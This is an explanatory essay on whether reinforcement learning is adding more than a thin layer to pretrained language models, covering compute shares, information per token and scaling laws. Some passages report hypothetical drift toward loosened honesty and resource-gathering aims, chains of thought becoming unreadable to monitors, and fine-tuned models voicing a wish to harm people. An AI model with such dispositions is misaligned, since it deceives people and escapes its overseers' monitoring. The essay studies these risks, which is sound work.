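# Observable signs that reinforcement learning is ceasing to be a thin layer on pretrained language models

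## What the thin-layer view claims and how a sign can count against it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict text, mostly written by people. They later use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. Many researchers hold the thin-layer view, which is that RL adds rather little. They think it selects and sharpens abilities, ways of reasoning and a character that the model had already picked up from human text. This view fitted the chatbots of 2023 reasonably well, but developers now rely on RL far more heavily, and it no longer obviously holds.

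### The stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a computer program or a web forum conversation, and predicts what comes next. It does this repeatedly across a very large body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well takes more than knowing how it is usually phrased. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a network has to multiply, and to continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs some representation of him. The model this stage produces is called the base model. It can already act as a crude assistant if someone formats the prompt as a dialogue with a helpful AI, because a helpful reply is then the most likely continuation.

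Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of example conversations that show the behaviour the developer wants. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its score is the reward. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need that second model. According to the RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a scoring function returns a positive reward when the answer is correct and zero otherwise. For mathematics, it can compare the result with a known answer, and for code it can run tests. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use the method successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

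To see what an update does, suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24. A quarter of the time it splits the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and reaches 408; otherwise it guesses wrong. The trainer samples eight rollouts (complete attempts), and two of them split the product. A checking program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The update changes the network's weights in proportion to these differences, making every token of the two successful rollouts more probable and every token of the six failures less probable. In the simplest version of the calculation, where a single number (the log-odds) sets the choice between the two methods and the step size is 1, the probability of splitting rises from 25% to about 29%, and many repetitions push it towards 100%.

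Nothing in this example taught the model how to split a product. If all eight rollouts had failed, each would have scored exactly the average and the update would have been zero. The update is also zero when all eight succeed, which is why, as the RLHF Book notes, many developers restrict RL to problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This need for some successes is the most intuitive support for the thin-layer view, because it suggests that RL can only strengthen what the model sometimes does anyway. But what the model sometimes does can change during training. Real rollouts contain thousands of steps, and some developers hold the harder problems back until later in the run. A model that has mastered moderate problems may begin to succeed occasionally on problems it could never have solved at the start, and RL can then build on those successes. How far this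 process can extend the model's abilities is an empirical question.

### From the cake to elicitation

The best-known image of the thin-layer view comes from Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook. In 2016, at the conference where he gave the talk *Predictive Learning*, he said that if intelligence is a cake, the bulk of it is unsupervised learning, the icing is supervised learning and the cherry is RL. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) has the full quotation. By unsupervised learning he meant learning to predict raw, unlabelled data. He based the proportions on a rough count of information, which he gave in his slides for *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017). A machine predicts a few bits now and then in pure RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in predictive learning, though he warned that those millions of bits are unreliable. On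 another slide he said that this was not a jab at RL. In his 2019 slides, LeCun renamed the bulk of the cake "self-supervised learning", in which a machine predicts any part of its input from any other part. Pretraining on text is a form of self-supervised learning.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the count more exact in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*. Take a one-token answer to which the model gives probability *p*. Supervised training reveals the right answer, which is worth −log₂ *p* bits. RL reveals only whether the model's own guess was right, which is worth at most −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. At *p* = 1/1,000 the supervised signal carries about 10 bits and the RL signal about a hundredth of one. At *p* = 1/2 both carry one bit, and above that the RL signal carries more. But under the usual scaling laws each tenfold improvement in *p* takes roughly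 the same amount of computation, so a model that starts from scratch spends most of its training where RL learns least. Long answers put RL at a further disadvantage, since the reward may arrive only after tens of thousands of tokens, while pretraining gets a signal from every token.

This explains well why developers pretrain first. It is a weaker argument about what RL changes, because the number of bits in a change is a poor measure of how much the change matters. A model's goals, or its rule for when to abandon an approach, may take very few bits to specify, but they could matter more for safety than all the facts the model has absorbed.

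Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) put the view in testable form in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without any RL, and asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. The workers rated the fine-tuned model's answer equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 58% against Google's Bard and in 43% against GPT-4.

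That is a striking result for 1,000 examples. It is fair evidence about manner but much weaker evidence about ability, because the prompts asked for things like advice, recipes and trip plans, the workers gave preferences between whole answers, and RLVR played no part. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism, that this line of work shows superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree but does not assess how much of alignment is superficial.

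Part of the trouble lies in words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, observe that supporters have cited small datasets, small changes to the weights and clever prompts as if these were separate proofs, while critics have read "capability" to mean that performance should saturate almost at once, and have then shown that it does not. Their remedy is to define the complexity of a task *T* at performance *δ* as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance:

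*C*(*T*, *δ*) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* on *T* ≥ *δ* }

A second quantity, *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*), allows the program to use a model's weights *θ*. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many tasks with a high *C*(*T*, *δ*) have a low *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) when *θ* comes from a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones, whose lengths give upper bounds. They tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on school mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong performance on some of these tasks. Getting the best performance from a checkpoint that was only pretrained typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training reduced that size by several orders of magnitude.

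Pretraining made the performance reachable, as the hypothesis predicts. But a one-gigabyte program itself contains a lot of information, so adding it seems to do more than surface what was already in the model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stated the current form of this view in a post OpenAI published in November 2026. In his simplified account, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on a lot of data, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or RL to "elicit the latent capabilities of that model". Elicitation means making a model reliably use an ability it already has. On this account, new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. Pachocki qualifies this by noting that chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, has drastically increased capabilities without improving the prediction score he proposes to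 track. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objecting that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture".

Pachocki also concedes that newer methods can blur the line between the stages. He went further in an earlier interview with *Nature*, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*, where he questioned whether pretraining and RL should count as separate stages at all, since reasoning models are "rooted in" what pretraining taught them. Distillation makes RL's contribution even harder to measure, because a model fine-tuned on the outputs of a heavily RL-trained model picks up some of RL's effects with little or no RL of its own. Measuring the layer therefore requires knowing where a model's training text came from as well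 as which algorithm processed it.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The thin-layer view bundles together four claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The compute claim is that RL uses little of the training compute. This is the easiest claim to measure but, on its own, the least consequential. A laboratory could use half its compute on RL and, if the argument from bits is right, still add only a small fraction of the information. But a rising share would give outsiders early warning that rewards have more opportunity to reshape the model, even when ordinary tests might show nothing unusual.

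The ability claim is that RL supplies little of what a model can do. Forecasts and safety limits rely on this claim. If abilities come from pretraining, an evaluator can examine the base model and get some idea of what models trained from it will be able to do. Pachocki's November post proposes that developers agree on limits, based on prediction scores and other measurements, that they would not cross until they can monitor AI better. If RL creates abilities that the prediction score does not reflect, a model could be well below such a limit and still do what the limit was meant to prevent.

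The reasoning claim holds that a model still reasons in writing much as people do, because it learned to do so from people. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that OpenAI relies mainly on reading this written reasoning to monitor its models. Training rewards results and leaves the chain of thought unsupervised, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But a reward that depends only on the result gives the model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable either, so the text stays in ordinary language mostly out of habit from pretraining. If RL weakens that habit, human overseers lose their best way to see what a model is about to do.

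The character claim concerns the assistant's dispositions, such as what it will refuse, how it behaves under pressure, and what it does when nobody seems to be watching. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one persona from the many that a base model can enact, and that people can therefore predict an assistant's behaviour by asking what sort of character it is. If a model's conduct followed the reward instead, its overseers would have much less basis for predicting what it would do in a situation that training had not covered.

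It is possible to accept one of these claims and doubt another, as Pachocki does. He is a clear advocate of the ability claim, and in *An Alien Mind* he describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking" something pretrained models could already do. But in the same essay he doubts that a character drawn from pretraining will survive strong optimisation. He writes that a model that thinks broadly aligned thoughts can learn, with enough training on very hard objectives, to bend those thoughts to fit the goal. The reverse combination is also possible, since RL might teach a new method of proof without changing the assistant's manners.

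### The rival expectation

Proponents of the main alternative to the thin-layer view accept that pretraining matters, and that fine-tuning and weak RL mostly select among personas, making the model more like one sort of writer in its training text and less like another. They expect this to stop being true as RL gets stronger. Strong RL favours whatever earns the reward, whether or not any human character would do it, and they argue that at some point it builds cognition of its own. As evidence, they cite chains of thought that become harder for people to read under heavy training. If RL were only choosing between human-like characters, the reasoning ought to have stayed human-like. They do not claim to know where the transition falls.

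Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, described a version of this in the online discussion of *the persona selection model*. In the scenario, pretraining gives a model flexible machinery for simulating authors, and alignment training then fixes one author in place, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Further training to act as an agent on long tasks gradually distorts that assistant. Its concept of honesty stretches until convenient phrasing no longer counts as a lie. Aims such as gathering resources start as means of being helpful, but justifying them takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so the justification fades and the aims remain. In the next model, which is trained more intensely, the original identity is unrecognisable. Kokotajlo stressed that he imagines the same assistant throughout, rather than a second, hidden agent taking over, but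 so distorted that calling it a simulated character becomes misleading. Sam Marks replied that the result would relate to the original persona as the forelimbs of mammals relate to their common ancestral form.

The scenario lays out a sequence that readers can check against events: spending on RL grows, the concepts behind the persona change, and then the persona disappears. The scenario itself is not evidence that this will happen.

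### When an observation counts

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind, and an indicator is a quantity that bears on that question. For somebody who plans to set safety limits from base models alone, one crux is whether RL can give a model an ability that no amount of sampling would draw out of its base model. An indicator for it is the fraction of problems that a trained model solves and its base model misses in a thousand attempts, though this is imperfect because the base model might have succeeded on attempt 1,001. People on the same side can have different cruxes. Somebody whose safety plan depends on reading chains of thought might not be much alarmed to learn that RL can add such abilities, so long as the text stayed legible and faithful to the model's reasoning.

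An observation is evidence that RL has stopped being a thin layer only if it is more probable when that is true than when it is false. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how strong the evidence is. Suppose a researcher gives 25% credence to the claim that RL has stopped being a thin layer, and some sign has an 80% probability of appearing if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. The prior odds are 1 to 3. The sign is twice as probable if the claim is true, so seeing it doubles the odds to 2 to 3 and raises the credence to 40%. If the researcher looks properly and does not find the sign, the odds fall to 1 to 9 and the credence to 10%, because its absence has a probability of 20% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. In this example the sign's absence is stronger evidence than its presence, since it changes the odds by a factor of three rather than two.

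Two such signs would raise the researcher's probability from 25% to 57% if they were independent, but they seldom are. A longer chain of thought, for example, might both raise a test score and make the text harder to read. Treating the two effects as separate evidence would count one cause twice.

Many alarming observations have a ratio close to 1. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on reading chains of thought. One cause he lists is better pretraining, which has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. The decline matters a great deal for safety, and it may look like an effect of RL, but it is weak evidence about how thick the layer is because someone who holds the thin-layer view would also expect better pretraining to have this effect.

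The threshold also has to be set before the result comes in. Otherwise, people can interpret almost any result to fit the theory they already hold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled value at which to call an adaptation superficial, and reported the whole trade-off between program length and performance instead of a verdict. That is sensible in a research paper, but a sign needs a threshold, so somebody has to choose one, admit that it is partly arbitrary, and keep to it.

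A dispute over *the persona selection model* illustrates the danger of counting a result as evidence when the opposite result would also have fit. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code had made it say, in unrelated conversations, that it wished to harm people. The paper counted this in favour of personas, because the sort of character who sabotages code is also the sort who means harm. One critic objected that a model that stayed friendly would also have matched the personas in its training text, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers who wish nobody ill. Marks, who co-wrote the paper, answered that the examples in question inserted vulnerabilities for no apparent reason and looked malicious. He also pointed to a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The critic granted that the objection was harder to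 make in this case, but maintained that surprising predictions made before the experiment would be much stronger evidence. That general point seems right, whoever had the better argument about the code.

If weak RL only selects personas, as the rival expectation allows, both views predict the same readings from a lightly trained model. Finding no departure from the thin-layer view in such a model is therefore little evidence for either. Informative measurements have to come from models that have had a great deal of RL, so the weight of every other sign depends on how much RL the developer has used.

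## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

RL compute share is the fraction of all training compute that a developer uses to generate rollouts and learn from them. Outsiders can rarely observe it, but they can work out what a given share would require, and a few developers have disclosed enough to give a rough idea of it.

### Counting operations and chip-hours

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Pretraining therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the parameters in that part count.

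Training on a rollout token takes more compute than training on a pretraining token, because the model has to generate the rollout token first. Generation takes about two operations per active parameter, and training takes the usual six. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which one group of chips generates rollouts while another updates the model. The total is about eight operations per active parameter for each token generated if the trainer uses every rollout. It falls towards two as the trainer discards more of them, for example because every attempt at a problem earned the same reward.

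Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and its developer pretrains it on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. At eight operations per parameter per token, RL matches that after 15 trillion rollout tokens, which is 500 million rollouts of 30,000 tokens each. If the model makes 500 attempts at every task, the developer needs a million tasks that a program can check reliably. The need for so many tasks helps explain why developers used little compute for RL at first.

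RL's share of training compute depends on whether it is measured in operations or in chip-hours, which are what a developer pays for. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In RL the model has to generate text, and each token depends on the one before, so the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory at every step and spends much of its time waiting. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL 5% to 20%, though its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%. If the true figures were 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, an RL stage with 20% of the operations would take 38% of the chip-hours, and an RL stage with half the chip-hours would perform 29% of the operations. A developer's statement that RL used "half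 our compute" is therefore hard to interpret without the unit.

RL's share of compute also depends on whether the count includes experiments. Denain and Wu, who write for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's over roughly the following year. RL may need more trial and error than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model with 32 billion parameters, reports that post-training took about nine days and that the team ran each stage several times to find good settings because the theory of RL is less developed. Pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours. As far as anyone can tell, the figures below refer to final runs.

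### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without example solutions, is the best early case. Khatri and colleagues put its RL at 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. The percentage looks like a ratio of chip-hours, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a reported 2.8 million hours for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1-Zero was built on. It also calculates that V3's training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

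The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports Epoch's estimate for R1 as about 6 × 10²³ operations, which would be a fifth of V3's total. That is too high to cover only R1-Zero's 100,000 H800-hours of RL. Even at the peak speed that Denain and Wu use, an H800 would perform only 3.6 × 10²³ operations in that time, and RL runs far below peak. At 5% to 20% of peak, R1-Zero's RL comes to between 0.6% and 2.5% of V3's operations. Epoch's number may cover more stages, because "reasoning training" has no agreed definition. If estimates for a fairly open developer differ this much, estimates for closed ones need very wide error bars.

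According to The Decoder, OpenAI has disclosed that it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, but not how much either model used. Epoch takes "reasoning compute" to mean the RL stage alone. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord illustrates that if o1's total training compute was 1.01 times its pretraining compute, o3's would have been 1.1 times, and RL's share of the total would have risen from 1% to 9%. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still called laboratories' spending on RL "generally small" relative to pretraining.

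A month later, xAI claimed much more RL compute in its launch video for Grok 4. Ord reads the video's chart of pretraining and RL compute as suggesting that the two had become roughly equal. A chart in a launch video is weak evidence, and equal chip-hours would mean that RL used well under half the operations. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close.

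The clearest claim that post-training compute has exceeded pretraining compute comes from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining that model had. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a later model, says that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". If so, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as the Chinese company Moonshot had used to pretrain the base model. But the 85% includes further next-token training on code as well as RL, so RL's share might be anything up to that figure.

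Cursor also started from another company's finished base model, so it had only post-training left to spend money on. Its share is therefore weak evidence of how a developer paying for both pretraining and post-training would divide its compute. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. A breakdown of that model's compute would be far more informative.

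Other evidence from 2026 is about emphasis more than compute. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis write that laboratories are "laser focused" on scaling RL compute, though pretraining continues to improve. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager at the data company Scale AI who said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. That figure measures only what customers buy from one vendor. Developers get most pretraining text elsewhere, so RL's share of Scale AI's work could double without any change in how developers divide their compute.

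In May 2025, Epoch analyst Josh You estimated that typical reasoning stages used 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, while the largest complete training runs used more than 10²⁶. Reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, a pace that would close a gap of 100 to 1,000 times in 6 to 15 months. He expected it could catch up as soon as 2026, after which its growth would slow to about fourfold a year, in line with the rest of the industry. xAI's chart, taken at face value, shows RL compute catching up sooner than he forecast. Cursor's crossing in February 2026 falls within the forecast window, but Cursor is a much less typical developer. The forecast can't be checked for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because there is no public breakdown of their training compute. Epoch did not separate RL from pretraining in its March 2026 study of final training runs either, and noted that companies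 rarely disclose how they allocate their compute.

### Whether a rational laboratory would aim for parity

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, tried to deduce the split from economics in a blackboard lecture for Patel's podcast. He started from the rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, the total is often lowest near the point where the two are equal. A developer pays for pretraining, RL and inference (running the finished model). With more training, a smaller model can be good enough, and it is cheaper to run. Pope therefore guessed that a developer would spend about a third on each. He counted six operations per parameter for a pretraining token, two to six for an RL token and two for an inference token, and added a further cost because generation is slow.

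The number of parameters then cancels out, and the token counts for all three uses are within a small factor of one another. To check this, Pope assumed that a model handles 50 million inference tokens per second over a two-month life, which he rounded to 200 trillion tokens in total. Patel had heard a rumour that pretraining used 150 trillion. They agreed that both figures were guesses and matched only loosely. Patel also suggested that training as a whole might take half the compute and inference the other half, and Pope replied that he couldn't argue for one split over the other.

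The rule of thumb that the two amounts of compute should be equal doesn't always hold. Suppose the first falls in proportion to *x*⁻ᵖ and the second rises in proportion to *x*^q. Their total is smallest when *p* times the first equals *q* times the second, so they should be equal only if *p* = *q*. If *p* is a half and *q* is one, the best plan uses twice as much compute for the first as for the second. Finding the right split therefore requires measured values of *p* and *q*, which Pope said he didn't have.

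Two papers estimate how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint scaling law, a formula that predicts the reward after RL from the model's size, its pretraining tokens and its RL compute. It compares 400 ways of dividing the compute at each budget and finds that the best RL share rises with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also includes supervised fine-tuning. It finds that pretraining always receives the largest share, while RL's best share first rises and then falls as the budget grows. The first result extrapolates to recipes that nobody trained and the second comes from a simplified model, so neither establishes what a frontier laboratory should do. Together, they weaken the assumption that RL's share must keep rising with the budget.

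RL compute could also reach parity with pretraining compute while RL remains a thin layer. A sensible laboratory moves money between stages until another dollar earns about the same return in each. Pretraining might have produced nearly all of the model's abilities and still have reached the point where more spending adds little. An even split would then reflect the returns on additional spending, and would be almost no evidence of where the existing abilities came from.

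### What additional RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large public study of how RL performance grows with compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems they had held back. Their formula is

*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

where *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *C* the RL compute so far, *A* the ceiling, *C*mid the compute that delivers half the possible gain and *B* the steepness of the climb. Say a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 hours and *B* equal to 1. It reaches 40% at 10,000 hours, 52% at 40,000 and just under 58% at 160,000. The first quadrupling adds 12 points and the second fewer than six.

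They tested the formula on an 8-billion-parameter model by fitting the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and extending the run to 100,000. The later measurements followed the prediction closely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives such curves from a model in which RL changes how often a system picks each reasoning strategy. In the paper's experiments, how reliably such curves predicted performance later in training depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

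Part of the apparent limit that the base model places on RL comes from the training recipe, so a performance ceiling doesn't clearly support the thin-layer view. In the study, computing the network's last layer in higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and changing the update formula also moved it. Other methods that looked better at small budgets fell behind at large ones, which makes early plateaus hard to interpret.

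Ord is more pessimistic about RL's returns, based on OpenAI's own models. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two graphs of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In one, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, half the slope. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. The training curves for o1 and o3 together covered about that range and rose from 26% to 88%. Ord found a similar pattern in finished products. o3 was trained with ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match it.

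Developers accepted this trade-off because RL initially used so little compute. Ord estimates that they had increased RL compute about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling their total training cost. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by nearly ten. He also estimates that matching the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through RL alone would take a further millionfold increase, which no one could afford. If he is right, RL's share of training compute should level off soon after it matches pretraining's, because further gains become so expensive.

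Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve, but questions the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, there were few data points, and the slope depends on details nobody outside the company could see. Better methods also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with their recipe as with the standard one on comparable tests. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison cuts the number of tenfold increases RL needs from four to two, which reduces 10,000 to 100. Epoch cautions that those experiments were much smaller than o1 and o3. It expects that OpenAI has improved its RL considerably since then, partly because the company had little reason to economise while RL was cheap.

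Epoch's objection seems strong enough to rule out treating 10,000 as a constant. It doesn't show that RL now scales well, which would require recent curves from a large model. Both sides are also discussing benchmark scores, and a stage of training could improve AIME scores only slightly for the compute it uses but still change how a model behaves when it works alone for a day.

### Whether the share measures influence

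Reinforcement learning provides less information per token as rollouts get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that a pretraining token provides at most 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 for most of the run, once the model has learned to predict text fairly well. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for the whole attempt, regardless of length. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token for reasoning chains of 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth of a bit per token for agents that write a million tokens per task.

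In the worked case above, 20 trillion pretraining tokens at 3 bits each provide 60 trillion bits, while the 500 million rollouts provide at most 500 million. RL therefore supplies less than one part in 100,000 of the information, even though the two stages use the same number of operations. A 50% share of compute is weak evidence that RL did half the work of making the model.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, which a model may not reach in either stage. A reward with partial credit could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Much of the information in pretraining data is also of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas success or failure at a task nearly always matters to that task. He guesses that learning from so little information makes RL's gains narrow. RL can take a model very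 far in the areas where developers train it, as it did with game-playing systems, but it should produce fewer of the unexpected abilities that came with each larger GPT model.

The objection that goals may take very few bits to specify applies here too. If the model can already enact a million characters, picking one takes only 20 bits. The 500 million bits in the worked case would fill about 60 megabytes, roughly 400 times the size of the 151-kilobyte programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to get strong performance on some tasks. RL can therefore supply more than enough information to change what a model aims at or when it gives up, even if it adds hardly any facts.

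This objection leaves much of the thin-layer view intact. Twenty bits are enough to select a character only because pretraining supplied the million to choose from. Specifying an entirely new character, or a method of reasoning with no precedent in human text, would take more bits. The bit count is best treated as fairly good evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from, weaker evidence about its skills, and very poor evidence about its goals.

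Compute share is also an imperfect measure of RL's influence because developers can spend the same RL budget in very different ways. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides a fixed budget between generating attempts, updating the model and evaluating rewards, and finds that the best split depends on model size and how much compute the reward takes to evaluate. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. Suppose one laboratory trains on every attempt its model generates and another trains on one in eight. With the same model and the same number of operations, the second generates almost three times as many attempts but trains on only about a third as many. Their RL shares are identical, but the first laboratory's model has had much more opportunity to change, although even a great deal of learning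 may change the weights only slightly.

### Where one stage ends and another begins

All these figures rely on a distinction between pretraining and RL that is becoming less clear. Many developers now add mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text but on a smaller, selected mixture, often rich in code and mathematics. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes such a phase, in which Cursor continued pretraining Moonshot's model on mostly code before starting large-scale RL. The team found that lower prediction loss after this phase led to better results from RL. Mid-training uses the method of pretraining to prepare a model for RL, so a company could count it with either. Composer 2.5's 85% shows how much a figure can depend on that choice.

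RL can also start before pretraining ends. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (Bansal, 2026) describes applying RL to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points during pretraining on 50 billion tokens. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18% in the best of four runs, but some runs from copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens didn't improve at all. On harder competition problems, RL helped but never matched fine-tuning on worked solutions. The experiment didn't use the RL-trained copies in further pretraining. Other groups have proposed using RL on ordinary pretraining text. If that becomes common, "the share of compute after pretraining" will no longer be a useful quantity, and developers will have to count operations by the type of update.

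Compute is hardest to classify when one model's output becomes training text for the next. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes RL as a way of making synthetic data. The developer uses compute to generate many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to predict those much as it learned to predict internet text. A laboratory can save these successful attempts and add them to the next model's pretraining data. Learning from them then takes six operations per parameter, which are counted as pretraining even though a reward selected the attempts.

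In the earlier example of a model with 20 trillion pretraining tokens, 5 trillion rollout tokens would make RL's share of training operations 25%. If an earlier RL-trained model wrote 4 trillion of the pretraining tokens, learning from its output would take another 15% of the operations, so 40% would depend on RL in some way. That is an upper limit, because such a model still writes largely in the manner it learned from people. But the ordinary share, which counts only the new model's own RL, would stay at 25% however much of the pretraining text came from such models, and it would fall if that text let the developer run less RL.

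Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a small model, used under 10²⁰ operations for its reasoning stage, less than a thousandth of the figure The Decoder gives for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Both models relied heavily on data generated by other AI systems, and the figures exclude the compute used to train those systems. An evaluator who saw only these figures would conclude that RL had barely affected Phi-4-reasoning.

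### What share would count

A reasonable threshold is that RL takes at least half of the operations in the final run, with mid-training counted separately. A leading developer would have to reach it in two successive generations of models, each built on a newly pretrained base. Half is partly arbitrary, but around that point RL is no longer a minor expense, and any large increase competes with the developer's other spending. Requiring two generations guards against counting a single experiment or a brief catch-up from a low starting point. Requiring a new base excludes companies in Cursor's position. None of the figures above meets this test, though xAI's chart might count for one generation if its bars represent operations.

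Suppose an auditor confirmed that a developer had met this criterion. Someone who thinks RL has become more than a thin layer might have given that result an 80% chance. Someone who thinks RL is still a thin layer might reasonably have given it 60%, because diminishing returns to pretraining could produce the same split. With those estimates, a researcher who was 25% confident that RL had become more than a thin layer would move only to 31%. An RL share below 10% over the same two generations would directly support the compute claim, but it would also make those models poor subjects for testing the other claims. The share is therefore most useful for choosing which models to examine.

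## Whether gains still track how well the base model predicts text

If pretraining supplies nearly everything a model can do, then two models whose base versions predict text equally well should be about equally capable, however much RL each has had. Outsiders couldn't check this on the leading models, because developers kept their prediction scores secret. OpenAI published its scores on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December, but senior scientists at the two companies interpreted them quite differently.

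### Pretraining loss and the test it allows

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is a base model's average surprise per token on text it did not see in training. If the text has *N* tokens, and the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes in position *i*, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The losses on these tokens are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11, which average 0.83. The third token accounts for more than two thirds of the total, and doubling its probability to 0.2 would cut the average to 0.66. Much of the improvement in loss therefore has to come from tokens that are hard to guess, such as the result of a calculation or the name of a function defined many pages earlier.

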